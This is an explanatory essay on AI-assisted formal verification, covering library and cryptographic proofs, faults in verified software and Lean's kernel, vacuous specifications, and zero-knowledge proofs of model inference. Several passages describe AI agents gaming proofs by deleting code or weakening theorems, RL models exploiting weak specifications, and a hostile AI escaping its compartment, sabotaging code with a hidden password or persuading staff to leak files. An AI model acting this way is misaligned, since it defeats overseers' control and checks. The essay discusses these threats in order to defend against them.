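Programmers write most of these libraries in C or C++, and a compiler translates them into machine instructions. A proof about the C code leaves the compiler in the trusted base. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) warns that the compiler may have a fault, someone may have tampered with it, or its developers may interpret the rules of C differently from seL4's developers. One solution is to verify the compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) names CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness from 2005, as one of the first large successes of this kind. Another solution is to verify the machine code itself, as seL4's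 developers eventually did. Anthropic and Theorem did this from the start.

They chose the RISC-V instruction set, which is simple enough to describe mathematically without enormous effort. But Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The theorem doesn't cover the same library compiled for another processor, because the compiled instructions are different.

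Leip's employer, the security company Zellic, has been working with a partner on x86, the instruction set of most servers, which is harder to verify than RISC-V. For example, the RISC-V version of a routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and four jumps, while the version that the standard Linux library uses on Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. About six weeks after starting, the team published a Lean proof that covers every run of one complete x86 program. The proof assumes the exact processor in the team's test machine, and it allows the program to crash while starting up.

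The RISC-V proofs also assume that a program does one thing at a time and contains its own copy of every library it uses. Most large programs do several things at once and load shared libraries when they start. OpenNET lists both among the risks that the proofs don't cover, along with abnormal hardware behaviour.

### What a failed proof reveals

If some input can crash a program, the theorem is false, so no valid proof exists. The agent gets stuck, for example because it can't show that a position in a list always stays within the list. Working out why often reveals an input that causes the crash. The agent repairs the library, the software generates a new theorem for the repaired version, and the agent tries again. This process uncovered hundreds of bugs, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

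Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. For example, a program might reserve 100 bytes of memory for each byte of input and store the total in a 32-bit number. Once the input reaches about 43 MB, the total no longer fits and wraps round to a small number, so the program reserves far too little memory. A proof has to cover this case because 43 MB is under the theorem's limit on input size. If the program reserved only 60 bytes per byte of input, the failure would begin at about 72 MB, which is over the limit, so the theorem would be true even though the program still had the bug. The authors can raise the limit, but they then have to redo the proof.

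An agent that is allowed to change the program can also cheat. It could delete the library's contents, which would make the theorem easy to prove because a program that exits immediately never crashes. OSS-Verify therefore penalises changes to the library, rewards the agent for proving which inputs a change affects, and logs every change for an audit. Users benefit from a repair only if the library's maintainers adopt it, because the proof for a repaired library doesn't cover the old version on people's computers.

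### The limits of a crash test

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification. Their example is an invented library that reads a stream of data in pieces. When a program asks for more bytes than remain, the library should return only the rest, but it mistakenly compares the request with the total length of the stream. Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40, then for 40 more. The second read starts at byte 40 and continues 16 bytes past the end, into memory that might hold private data. The harness opens the stream, reads from it once and closes it, so it never triggers the bug, and the theorem about the harness is true even though the library is unsafe.

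The team checked how much of each library the real harnesses use. Of the 123 libraries, 32 had publicly released proofs, and the team studied 29 of them. On average, the harnesses called 22% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads and writes a common data format, they called 6.5%. These figures may exaggerate the gap in security, since attackers mostly reach a library through the functions that read outside data, and fuzz harnesses usually call those. But a function counts as covered even if the harness calls it only once, in one order, so the figures miss gaps like the one in the example.

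Lim and colleagues had AI agents write broader harnesses and then reviewed the harnesses themselves. A broader harness interprets its input as a list of commands, such as "open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close", and skips any command that the library's documentation forbids at that point. "Every input" then means every permitted way of using the library. The new harnesses call 89% of the functions on average. The team left out the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each offers more than 2,000 functions, and people could not properly review a harness that large. When the researchers ran the new harnesses as ordinary fuzz tests, they found more bugs.

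They have not proved theorems about the new harnesses. That will be harder because a proof about a single read can follow the program from start to finish, but a proof about any number of reads needs a fact that stays true throughout, like the one about the payment gate's running total. Here, that fact is that the current position never passes the end of the stream. It is true when the stream opens, and a correct read keeps it true, but the faulty read can make it false, so the proof would fail at the bug. In real libraries, functions share memory and keep complicated records, and an agent would have to discover the right facts about both.

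### Proofs about Signal's encryption

Three weeks after Anthropic's study, Google DeepMind published a proof of properties that matter more directly to users. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied a team of AI agents to libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One agent wrote the specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel verified it against the approved specification.

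The proofs cover the handshake in which two phones agree on a secret key, and how the phones keep replacing their keys during a conversation. The agents proved forward secrecy, so a thief who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. They also proved post-compromise security, which means that the conversation can become private again after a theft once the phones have exchanged new keys, and authentication, which prevents a stranger from posing as one of the two people. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to link such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used encryption protocol.

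The project includes both main kinds of cryptographic proof. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. Computational proofs allow the attacker any feasible calculation, but usually assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. If someone finds a fast way to solve one of those problems, a proof that relies on it remains valid but no longer shows that the encryption is secure.

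The project produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), mentions only "over three million". The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of ARM machine code. An outside expert would need weeks to review them. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the verified program is a harness that handles conversations between two people and contains only part of libsignal. A proof about encryption also can't prevent spyware on a phone from reading messages off the screen.

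### Proofs about a copy of the program

A less laborious method is to have an AI translate a program into a proof language and prove things about the translation. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) did this for the program that runs most Python code, including much of the software used to build AI. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 translated its functions into Lean line by line. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent had to approve the work. They have finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the program. The work led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

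Anthropic has applied a similar method to software for its own agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recounts how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise in Lean the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. This produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this as a way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove the toolkit correct. The proofs are about the Lean version, so they could miss a bug if the real code differs from it.

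Tests can make such a difference less likely. In another part of Anthropic's study, Claude wrote a new interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and ordinary Python. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and about 850 programs behaved differently. OpenNET reports that these were known edge cases. This agreement is excellent for most uses, but in a program that contains a hostile AI, each known difference would give an attacker a place to start.

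### Which parts of an AI system proofs could cover

The most developed proofs are about isolation. RISC-V International's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021) announced a proof that a program on the seL4 kernel can change memory only if it holds a capability, a permission that the kernel issues and programs can't forge. A developer could put an AI agent in one compartment and the logs of its actions in another, and give the agent no capability to change the logs. For cloud computing, researchers have verified a module that protects a customer's virtual machine even if the provider's control software is hostile.

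AI companies mostly run their models on Linux, which is thousands of times the size of seL4. They could run Linux inside a compartment and use the verified kernel only to guard its boundary. The graphics processors that do most of the calculation would still need attention, because they can read and write memory without going through the main processor.

Proofs about libraries protect the same boundary. An agent that reads files from the internet relies on dozens of libraries to decode them, and a memory error in any one might let an attacker take control of the machine. A capable AI could look for the same errors to get out of its compartment. A proof of memory safety rules out these errors for the functions and inputs it covers.

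Access controls, which decide who may do what, are also a good target because their rules are already precise. A company might want to prove that no combination of roles lets an agent both create a supplier and approve a payment to it. Compilers for neural networks are harder to verify. CompCert's theorem is that the compiled program behaves as its source code requires, but a compiler for neural networks often reorders additions to save time, which changes the rounding. Its specification would have to state how much the results may differ.

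An inference server, the software that passes users' requests to a language model, combines several of these difficulties. A natural goal is to prove that one customer's messages never affect what another customer sees. The server handles thousands of requests at once, whereas the RISC-V proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time. Proofs about concurrent software exist, including one for a small teaching operating system on eight processor cores. Timing is another problem, because if the server saves work by reusing calculations from an earlier, identical prompt, a customer can tell from the quick answer that somebody else has sent that prompt. The seL4 Foundation excludes timing from its confidentiality proof and leaves developers to deal with it by experiment.

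### Reading a file and deceiving a person

"This process cannot read that file" is a property that people can prove because the operating system defines all its terms. A process is a running program. The kernel keeps records of processes, files and permissions, and every attempt to open a file goes through it. The property is roughly:

if process A has no permission for file F, no sequence of actions by A makes the kernel hand over F

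As with the payment gate, the proof holds whether A is a calculator or a hostile language model.

"This model will not deceive" has no such definition. Deception depends on the facts, on what the listener will conclude, and on the model's beliefs, which nobody can read reliably from its weights. The same statement, "The safety tests found no problems", is honest if someone ran the tests and deceptive if nobody did.

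The first property limits what a deceptive model can do, but deception can also get around it. An agent that can't read a file can persuade an employee to paste the contents into the chat. The kernel's theorem remains true, since the employee had permission to read the file. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send emails can also email the records to a stranger without exceeding its permissions. The company could forbid any process that has read the records from sending email, and prove that the rule holds, but then the agent couldn't answer customers' emails about their accounts.

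Proofs can address some fears about a model's conduct if people restate those fears as limits on its actions. A company afraid that an agent will delete the backups can deny it permission to delete them. The fear that an agent will sabotage the code it writes is harder to restate this way, because the agent needs permission to write code to do its job. The company can instead require a proof that each program meets its specification, and so check the code rather than the agent's intentions. Such a proof covers only what the specification includes, so a login program that provably never crashes might still accept a second password that only the AI knows.

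### What examples chosen by their makers can show

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Zellic chose what to verify, and all of them sell AI models or security services. This limits what readers can infer from the results about other software, but it doesn't weaken a theorem that a checker has accepted, since anyone who has the files can run the checker again. One success shows that a proof is possible for one program. Estimating the chances for the next program also requires knowing how the companies chose their examples and how often the agents failed. For example, 123 successes would be a rate of 95% if agents had attempted 130 libraries, but 12% if they had attempted 1,000.

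Choosing OSS-Fuzz probably made the task easier. Its libraries have a clear boundary and a ready-made harness, and fuzzing had already helped remove many of their bugs. By contrast, the software around a leading language model runs on many machines and may change every week. Each change to a verified program produces new machine code that the old proof does not cover. Even if a method is practical to use once, it may not be practical to repeat fifty times a year.

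In less than three weeks, three teams announced AI-assisted proofs about machine code, covering three instruction sets and using two proof assistants. The first success therefore probably did not depend on some peculiarity of Anthropic's tools. However, all three teams worked on programs much smaller and simpler than an inference server.

The 29 broader harnesses offer a fairer test. People outside the AI companies wrote them and published them as challenges before anyone had proved them, so failures will be as visible as successes. Two of the libraries have functions that keep no information between calls, which makes them the easiest to prove. If agents can prove only those two, the October results will have depended heavily on undemanding specifications. If agents can prove most of the 29, the remaining question for libraries of this kind will be whether people have described the permitted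 uses correctly.

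## Faults found in verified software

The faults people have found in verified software are evidence of how much assurance a proof gives in practice. Researchers searched systematically for such faults in C compilers in 2011 and in distributed systems in 2017. Newer cases come from encryption libraries, an AI-written compression library and Lean itself.

### A verified compiler and its competitors

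Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Each program has only one correct result under the rules of C. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the rest was probably wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

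One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a proof of correctness. The proof did not cover all of the front end, which reads the C code and converts it into a simpler form. Csmith found six bugs there that produced wrong programs. In one case, the compiled program reported that −1 was greater than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in a certain instruction. CompCert therefore tried to use −44,432, which doesn't fit. The assembler, which handles the next stage of translation, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

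Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in its verified middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it faster. They found bugs in this stage of every other compiler they tested.

For an observational study, this is strong evidence. CompCert's developers may have been unusually careful, but care alone would not explain why all the bugs were in parts the proof did not cover. Yang and colleagues had also tuned Csmith to find bugs in the middle of compilers. However, the programs Csmith generated contained no text strings, floating-point numbers or functions that call themselves, so the result is little evidence of how CompCert handled those.

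### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system spreads its work over several computers, which must stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines fail. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, partly with a tool that repeated and reordered network messages, and found 16 faults.

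| Where the fault was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | An IronFleet tool reported success if the program searching for a proof crashed |
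| Verified protocols | 0 | |

IronFleet's specification had a gap that verification did not reveal. Computers often resend a message when they get no reply, so a server that handles payments must recognise repeats or it may pay an invoice twice. IronFleet's server recognised repeats, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this behaviour, and the server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that other software could deal with repeats. Even so, a customer who read only that the server was "verified" could easily have expected more than had been proved.

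Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bugs reported over a year in four widely used unverified systems. Twelve were in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and 46 were in communication, recovery and logging, which are roughly the jobs of the prototypes' unverified code. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users, but the ratio is still informative. At that ratio, the 11 faults in the prototypes' unverified code would have come with about three protocol faults. They found none, which suggests that the proofs helped, although with numbers this small luck could explain some of the difference.

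The team also explains why a proof should help. A verified component can break a proved property only if the programmers make a mistake and a matching flaw in the specification or checker hides it, whereas in ordinary software the programmers' mistake alone is enough.

### Recent faults in unverified code and in models

Of all verified software, encryption libraries have the longest record of everyday use. Karthikeyan Bhargavan helped develop one of them, HACL\*, and gives its history in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Firefox and Linux include code from the library. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code that connects the library to different kinds of computer. This code is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

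A newer library, libcrux, has a more disputed record. In February 2026, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that made Signal fail to decrypt real messages. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. Kobeissi and Bhargavan both want developers to state precisely what their proofs cover, but these four cases show that users can't assume everything covered is safe.

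A proof can also fail because its model of the environment is wrong. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent ran 105 million tests on the AI-written version of the compression library zlib. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proofs assumed that the runtime worked. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 made the total wrap round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read in as much data as there was. The agent also crashed the part of the library that reads ZIP files, which had no proofs.

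Verdi had a similar weakness. Its proof did not cover memory use, and a server crashed when another had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. The function's logic was correct, but the server ran out of memory while running the code.

Translation can also introduce errors into a model. A tool called hax converts parts of libcrux from the programming language Rust into a language for writing proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identified several kinds of difference between the Rust code and the converted version.

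### Faults in proof checkers

The faulty tools that Fonseca and colleagues found were all outside the core that checks proofs. In July 2026, two faults were found in such a core, Lean's kernel.

Patrick Hulin found the first fault with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the fault to make the kernel accept any statement, true or false. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways.

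The second was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

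skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length an explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. Lean lets people define new kinds of data, and a definition can have a parameter that it never uses. In some nested definitions, the kernel dropped such parameters without checking them, so a proof could hide an invalid expression there. Nanoda, Bailey's checker, did check these parameters, but an unrelated fault made it accept this particular expression. Nanoda had received a repair for that fault the week before, and Lean's developers had a repair for theirs within an hour of the formal report. Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because it copies that part of the kernel's design.

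An attacker can therefore fool several checkers by using a different fault in each, as long as a single proof can exploit them all. That is still much harder than fooling one checker, and in this case it worked only against an out-of-date version of nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that the two faults surfaced so close together because AI models had become good enough to find them. If so, the same models will help developers remove such faults, but any that remain will be easier for an attacker to find.

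Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for untrusted proofs. The tool builds each proof in an isolated environment and compares its theorem with a trusted copy. It exports the proof as data, and a separate process outside that environment rechecks it with Lean's kernel, an external checker or both.

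Comparator blocks Hulin's attack because the malicious program and the kernel never run in the same process. It did not block Kumar's, because the exported proof still contained the expression that the kernel failed to check. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes the additional nanoda check as optional, but an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) tells anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update both checkers.

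### Why machine-written proofs move the weak point

Even a perfect checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and AI makes such proofs more likely. A team that spent years on a proof had good reason to make sure the theorem was worth proving, and other experts examined the result. The number of expert reviewers has not kept up with the growth in software described as verified. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand.

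AI can also undermine the double protection that Fonseca and colleagues describe. If the same AI writes the program and the specification, it may misunderstand the task the same way in both. An AI under pressure to produce an accepted proof can make the theorem easier to prove.

One way to do this is to assume something impossible. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how well AI translates mathematics into Lean. The original text contained a deliberate mistake: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI's translation added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem covers no cases. That makes it true in logic, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A specification for the payment gate would also cover no cases if it assumed that every payment was both above and below $100.

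Other theorems are trivially true, because a translation can look almost right and still lose the theorem's whole content. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the standard result that, under certain conditions, a curve has a highest point. Reversing the order of two phrases turns this into the claim that for every point, some point is at least as high, which is true of any curve because each point is as high as itself.

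Verification languages let programmers use an "assume" statement to make the verifier accept a claim without proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such statements concealed weakened specifications for Rust programs, and that the verifier still reported these programs as verified.

Training can encourage models to exploit weak specifications or write empty ones. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned rewards when a verifier accepted its programs. For one puzzle, the specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned the same non-negative number could pass. *SpecRL* (2026), which trained models to write specifications, gave no reward for empty ones. Without this rule, an empty specification that passed could score higher than a meaningful one that the verifier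 couldn't prove.

### How often the specification is wrong

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified programs. The AI attempted each of 164 short programming problems ten times, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result. For these, the verifier had proved little more than that the program would finish without certain kinds of error. The method's instructions didn't ask the AI for postconditions, so the 94.7% figure is better evidence of how little "verified" can mean than of how badly the AI performed.

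The team's method requires a postcondition linked to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of the verified programs in one set of Rust problems and 15% in another failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or tools may have caused some of these failures, but a weak specification can easily allow an incorrect program to pass verification. For example, if a program should return the largest number in a list, a specification that requires only a number of at least zero would allow it to return 0 for a list containing 5, 3 and 7.

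Newer models are much better at translating mathematics into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent using GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that Lean could read, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of them (27%) did not match the original. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, automatic judges rejected 54 translations, and a review of these found only four real errors. Opus 5.5 was one of the two AI reviewers, so it partly reviewed its own translations, although the review had agreed well with human judgements on earlier translations. Textbook theorems are also a favourable case, because mathematicians already agree on what they mean.

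Translation mistakes are more common when the original statement is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it misrepresented 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the incorrect ones. If a student multiplied two matrices of incompatible sizes, Lean could not process the statement, and the system often fixed the error to continue. Mistakes of this kind matter most for safety, because the purpose of checking is to catch false claims.

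Real software is harder still. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a test in which AI models write formal descriptions of existing systems. The descriptions scored close to 100% for correct form, but only about 46% for matching the code. When the SysMoBench team asked for a description of Etcd, a widely used distributed database, Claude returned more or less the one from the research paper behind Etcd's protocol. That description passed every automatic check but had little to do with how Etcd works.

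Some of these errors are easy to catch. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that deliberately breaks a program and then repeats the verification. If the proof still passed after someone deleted the $10,000 check from the payment gate, that would show that the specification does not cover the limit. *VerusEval* (2026) instead uses a verifier to determine whether an AI's specification is equivalent to, weaker than, or stronger than a trusted one. This is more thorough, but it works only where a trusted specification already exists.

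### Whether a good specification exists

Many systems have no precise specification to verify them against. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds argues that with enough money, people could verify GCC, a widely used C compiler, within a year by following the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler. He thinks they could not do the same for a web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a correct browser does. Dodds argues that good specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They also describe a system with a clear boundary, are accepted by its designers and users, and change little as it develops. Compilers, encryption libraries and operating-system kernels fit this description, but Dodds considers them a "tiny and very unrepresentative niche".

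Dodds also suggested that once a good specification exists, verification is expensive but not difficult. The AI-assisted proofs of 2026 fit this. As proofs became cheaper, companies applied them mostly to libraries and encryption, which were already on Dodds's list. But people can state important properties of a system even when it lacks a complete specification. Nobody can define a correct browser, but "never reads memory outside its limits" is precise, and Dodds gives a similar guarantee in Rust as an example of a useful specification.

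Keles concludes that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property they have proved, along with everything the proof assumes. Keles also thinks that a bug report is easier to judge than a proof, because anyone can run the failing input and see the failure, while a proof covers every input and so depends on all the definitions behind it. This is a fair point about persuading outsiders, but no number of bug reports can establish that no bugs remain.

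Tolmach and Klaus put more weight on the link between the model and the program. They want software with precise rules to translate programs into formal models, instead of an AI that interprets each program anew. The translation software can have errors too, but fixing a rule corrects the translation of every program that uses it. They also point out that people have to choose what to prove before any proof can start. For a queue shared by several programs, someone must decide whether the proof should show that items leave in the order they arrived, that the programs never block one another, or only that memory is safe.

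One reply to these worries is to prove properties of the compiled program instead of its source code. Keles accepts that this removes the compiler from the trusted base, which matters given how many compiler bugs Yang and colleagues found. It also lets one description of a processor serve programs in many languages. Neither CompCert's six front-end bugs nor the differences that Kobeissi found between Rust code and its translation could have invalidated a proof about compiled code. But the gap in IronFleet's specification and the two specification errors in HACL\* would remain. Errors in the description of the processor, like CompCert's, would also remain and could affect every proof that relies on it. Keles therefore thinks the approach solves only a small part of the problem. It solves a larger part for software with a simple specification, such as the payment gate.

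### No comparable record for AI models

Verified AI models have no such record of faults in everyday use. The verified networks are mostly experimental, and researchers deliberately caused the known failures, such as those from rounding. Nobody yet knows how often a network with a proof has failed in everyday use, or which part of the proof was at fault.

The methods behind the older studies may not carry over either. Yang and colleagues could recognise a wrong answer because C has a written standard and they had ten other compilers to compare with. Language models have no agreed standard for the right answer to most questions, and two good models may answer differently without either being faulty. To find faults in a model that came with a proof of honesty, someone would first have to work out which of its answers were lies. The software around a model could build up a record much sooner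 because its failures are easier to detect. For example, if a verified payment gate lets through $12,000 in a day, the bank statement will show it.

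## What an outside inspector can check

How much an outside inspector can check depends on their access to the AI model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide what access outsiders get to leading AI systems, and it is often limited to sending queries and reading the answers.

### What each level of access allows

An inspector with black-box access can send the model queries and read its answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that the results depend on how the inspector chooses the queries. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access includes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. An inspector may also ask for training records or access to the hardware.

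| What the inspector can examine | Claims this can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | The model gave a dangerous answer to this prompt, or failed on 2% of these prompts | How it answers other prompts, and whether customers get the same model |
| Weights | This model gives this answer to this prompt; a small network has a stated property for every input in a range | How the developer trained it, and whether customers get the same model |
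| Training records, such as data, code and logs | According to the records, the training run used this data and this much computing power | Whether the records are complete, and how the model will behave |
| Hardware | This chip is running this software | What other chips are running |

An inspector who has the weights can rerun the model to check whether it produced a given answer, but could still miss a flaw that the developer hid using cryptography. Companies may refuse to share the weights, but cryptographic proofs can verify some claims about a model while keeping its weights secret.

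### How a provider proves which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a particular secret model produces a given reply to a given prompt. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the parts that most of these proofs share.

The provider (the company running the model) first publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, but if the provider later changes them, they will no longer match it.

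The provider then turns the model's calculation into equations about whole numbers. Most of a language model's calculation is multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the results, which is easy to write this way. Functions such as softmax are harder, so the provider uses a public table of inputs and correct outputs, and proves that every input-output pair in its calculation of these functions appears in the table.

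Checking each equation separately would take about as long as running the model, and would reveal the weights. A method called sumcheck avoids this by testing the equations at random points. Suppose a tiny model has the secret weights 3 and 5, the inputs are 2 and 4, and the provider claims that the total is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The line W(t) = 3 + 2t passes through both weights, giving 3 when t is 0 and 5 when t is 1. Likewise, X(t) = 2 + 2t passes through both inputs. The provider multiplies the two lines and sends the inspector the result:

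g(t) = W(t) × X(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t²

The inspector first checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26. Then the inspector picks a random value of t, say 10, and calculates that g(10) is 506 and X(10) is 22. The provider reveals that W(10) is 23, with a short proof that this agrees with the commitment. Since 23 × 22 = 506, the inspector accepts.

If the provider had claimed a total of 25, it would have needed a false formula whose values at 0 and 1 add to 25, such as 6 + 9t + 4t². At t = 10 this gives 496 instead of 506, so the inspector would reject it. Two different formulas of this kind can have the same value for at most two values of t. If the inspector picks t at random from two billion values, a false claim has at most a one in a billion chance of passing, and real systems make the chance far smaller.

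Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms needs only about 20 rounds. The provider also has to link the calculations together. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) does this by proving each layer of the model separately and using fingerprints to show that one layer's output is the next layer's input. Providers usually derive the random values from a scrambled digest of everything they have already sent. This prevents them from choosing convenient values and lets anyone check the finished proof later.

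In the example, revealing W(10) = 23 leaks information about the secret weights, and one more such value would reveal both of them. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by mixing in random numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a faster system without this protection and estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. The system is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public, and for auditors.

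### What the proofs cost and cover

Once a reply is complete, a transformer can process all its tokens in one pass, and newer systems prove the whole text at once. In late 2025, *DiFR* called proving replies impractical, repeating an estimate that a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days to prove. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token.

The largest model so far was tested with FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with university and industry researchers. Pogorelec (2026) reports FlashProve's speed and proof size in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. All the systems below ran on a single data-centre or workstation GPU.

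| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in 13 minutes | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token | About 110 tokens per second | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | Yes |

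An inspector can check a FlashProve or Sable proof in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing one still takes a lot of computation. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally, so few providers would prove every reply.

Providers may not need to prove every reply. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its replies. If an inspector picks 100 past replies at random and demands a proof covering the whole of each one, the chance of missing the fraud is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The inspector would have to treat a missing proof as a failed check. At Sable's speed, 100 proofs of 4,096 tokens would take one GPU about two and a half hours and cost $6.40. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) cuts the cost by instead proving only a sample of the model's layers, and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model.

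What a proof covers matters as much as its speed. Solberg, who built a competing system, notes that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice. A cheaper model would often choose the same token. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and it doesn't check the random sampling that most chatbots use to choose their words. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling.

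Both systems' proofs also apply to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds differently from one run to the next. This version's top choice of word differs from the original's at 7–9% of positions for FlashProve and about 14% for Sable, and one different word can change the rest of a reply. A provider that wants to prove its replies must therefore serve the whole-number version, and an auditor should test that version too.

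*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking random pieces of the original calculation and allowing for rounding. So far Song has run the main proof on much smaller models, and a proof for a 600-million-parameter model took 450 seconds. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering both limits to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof.

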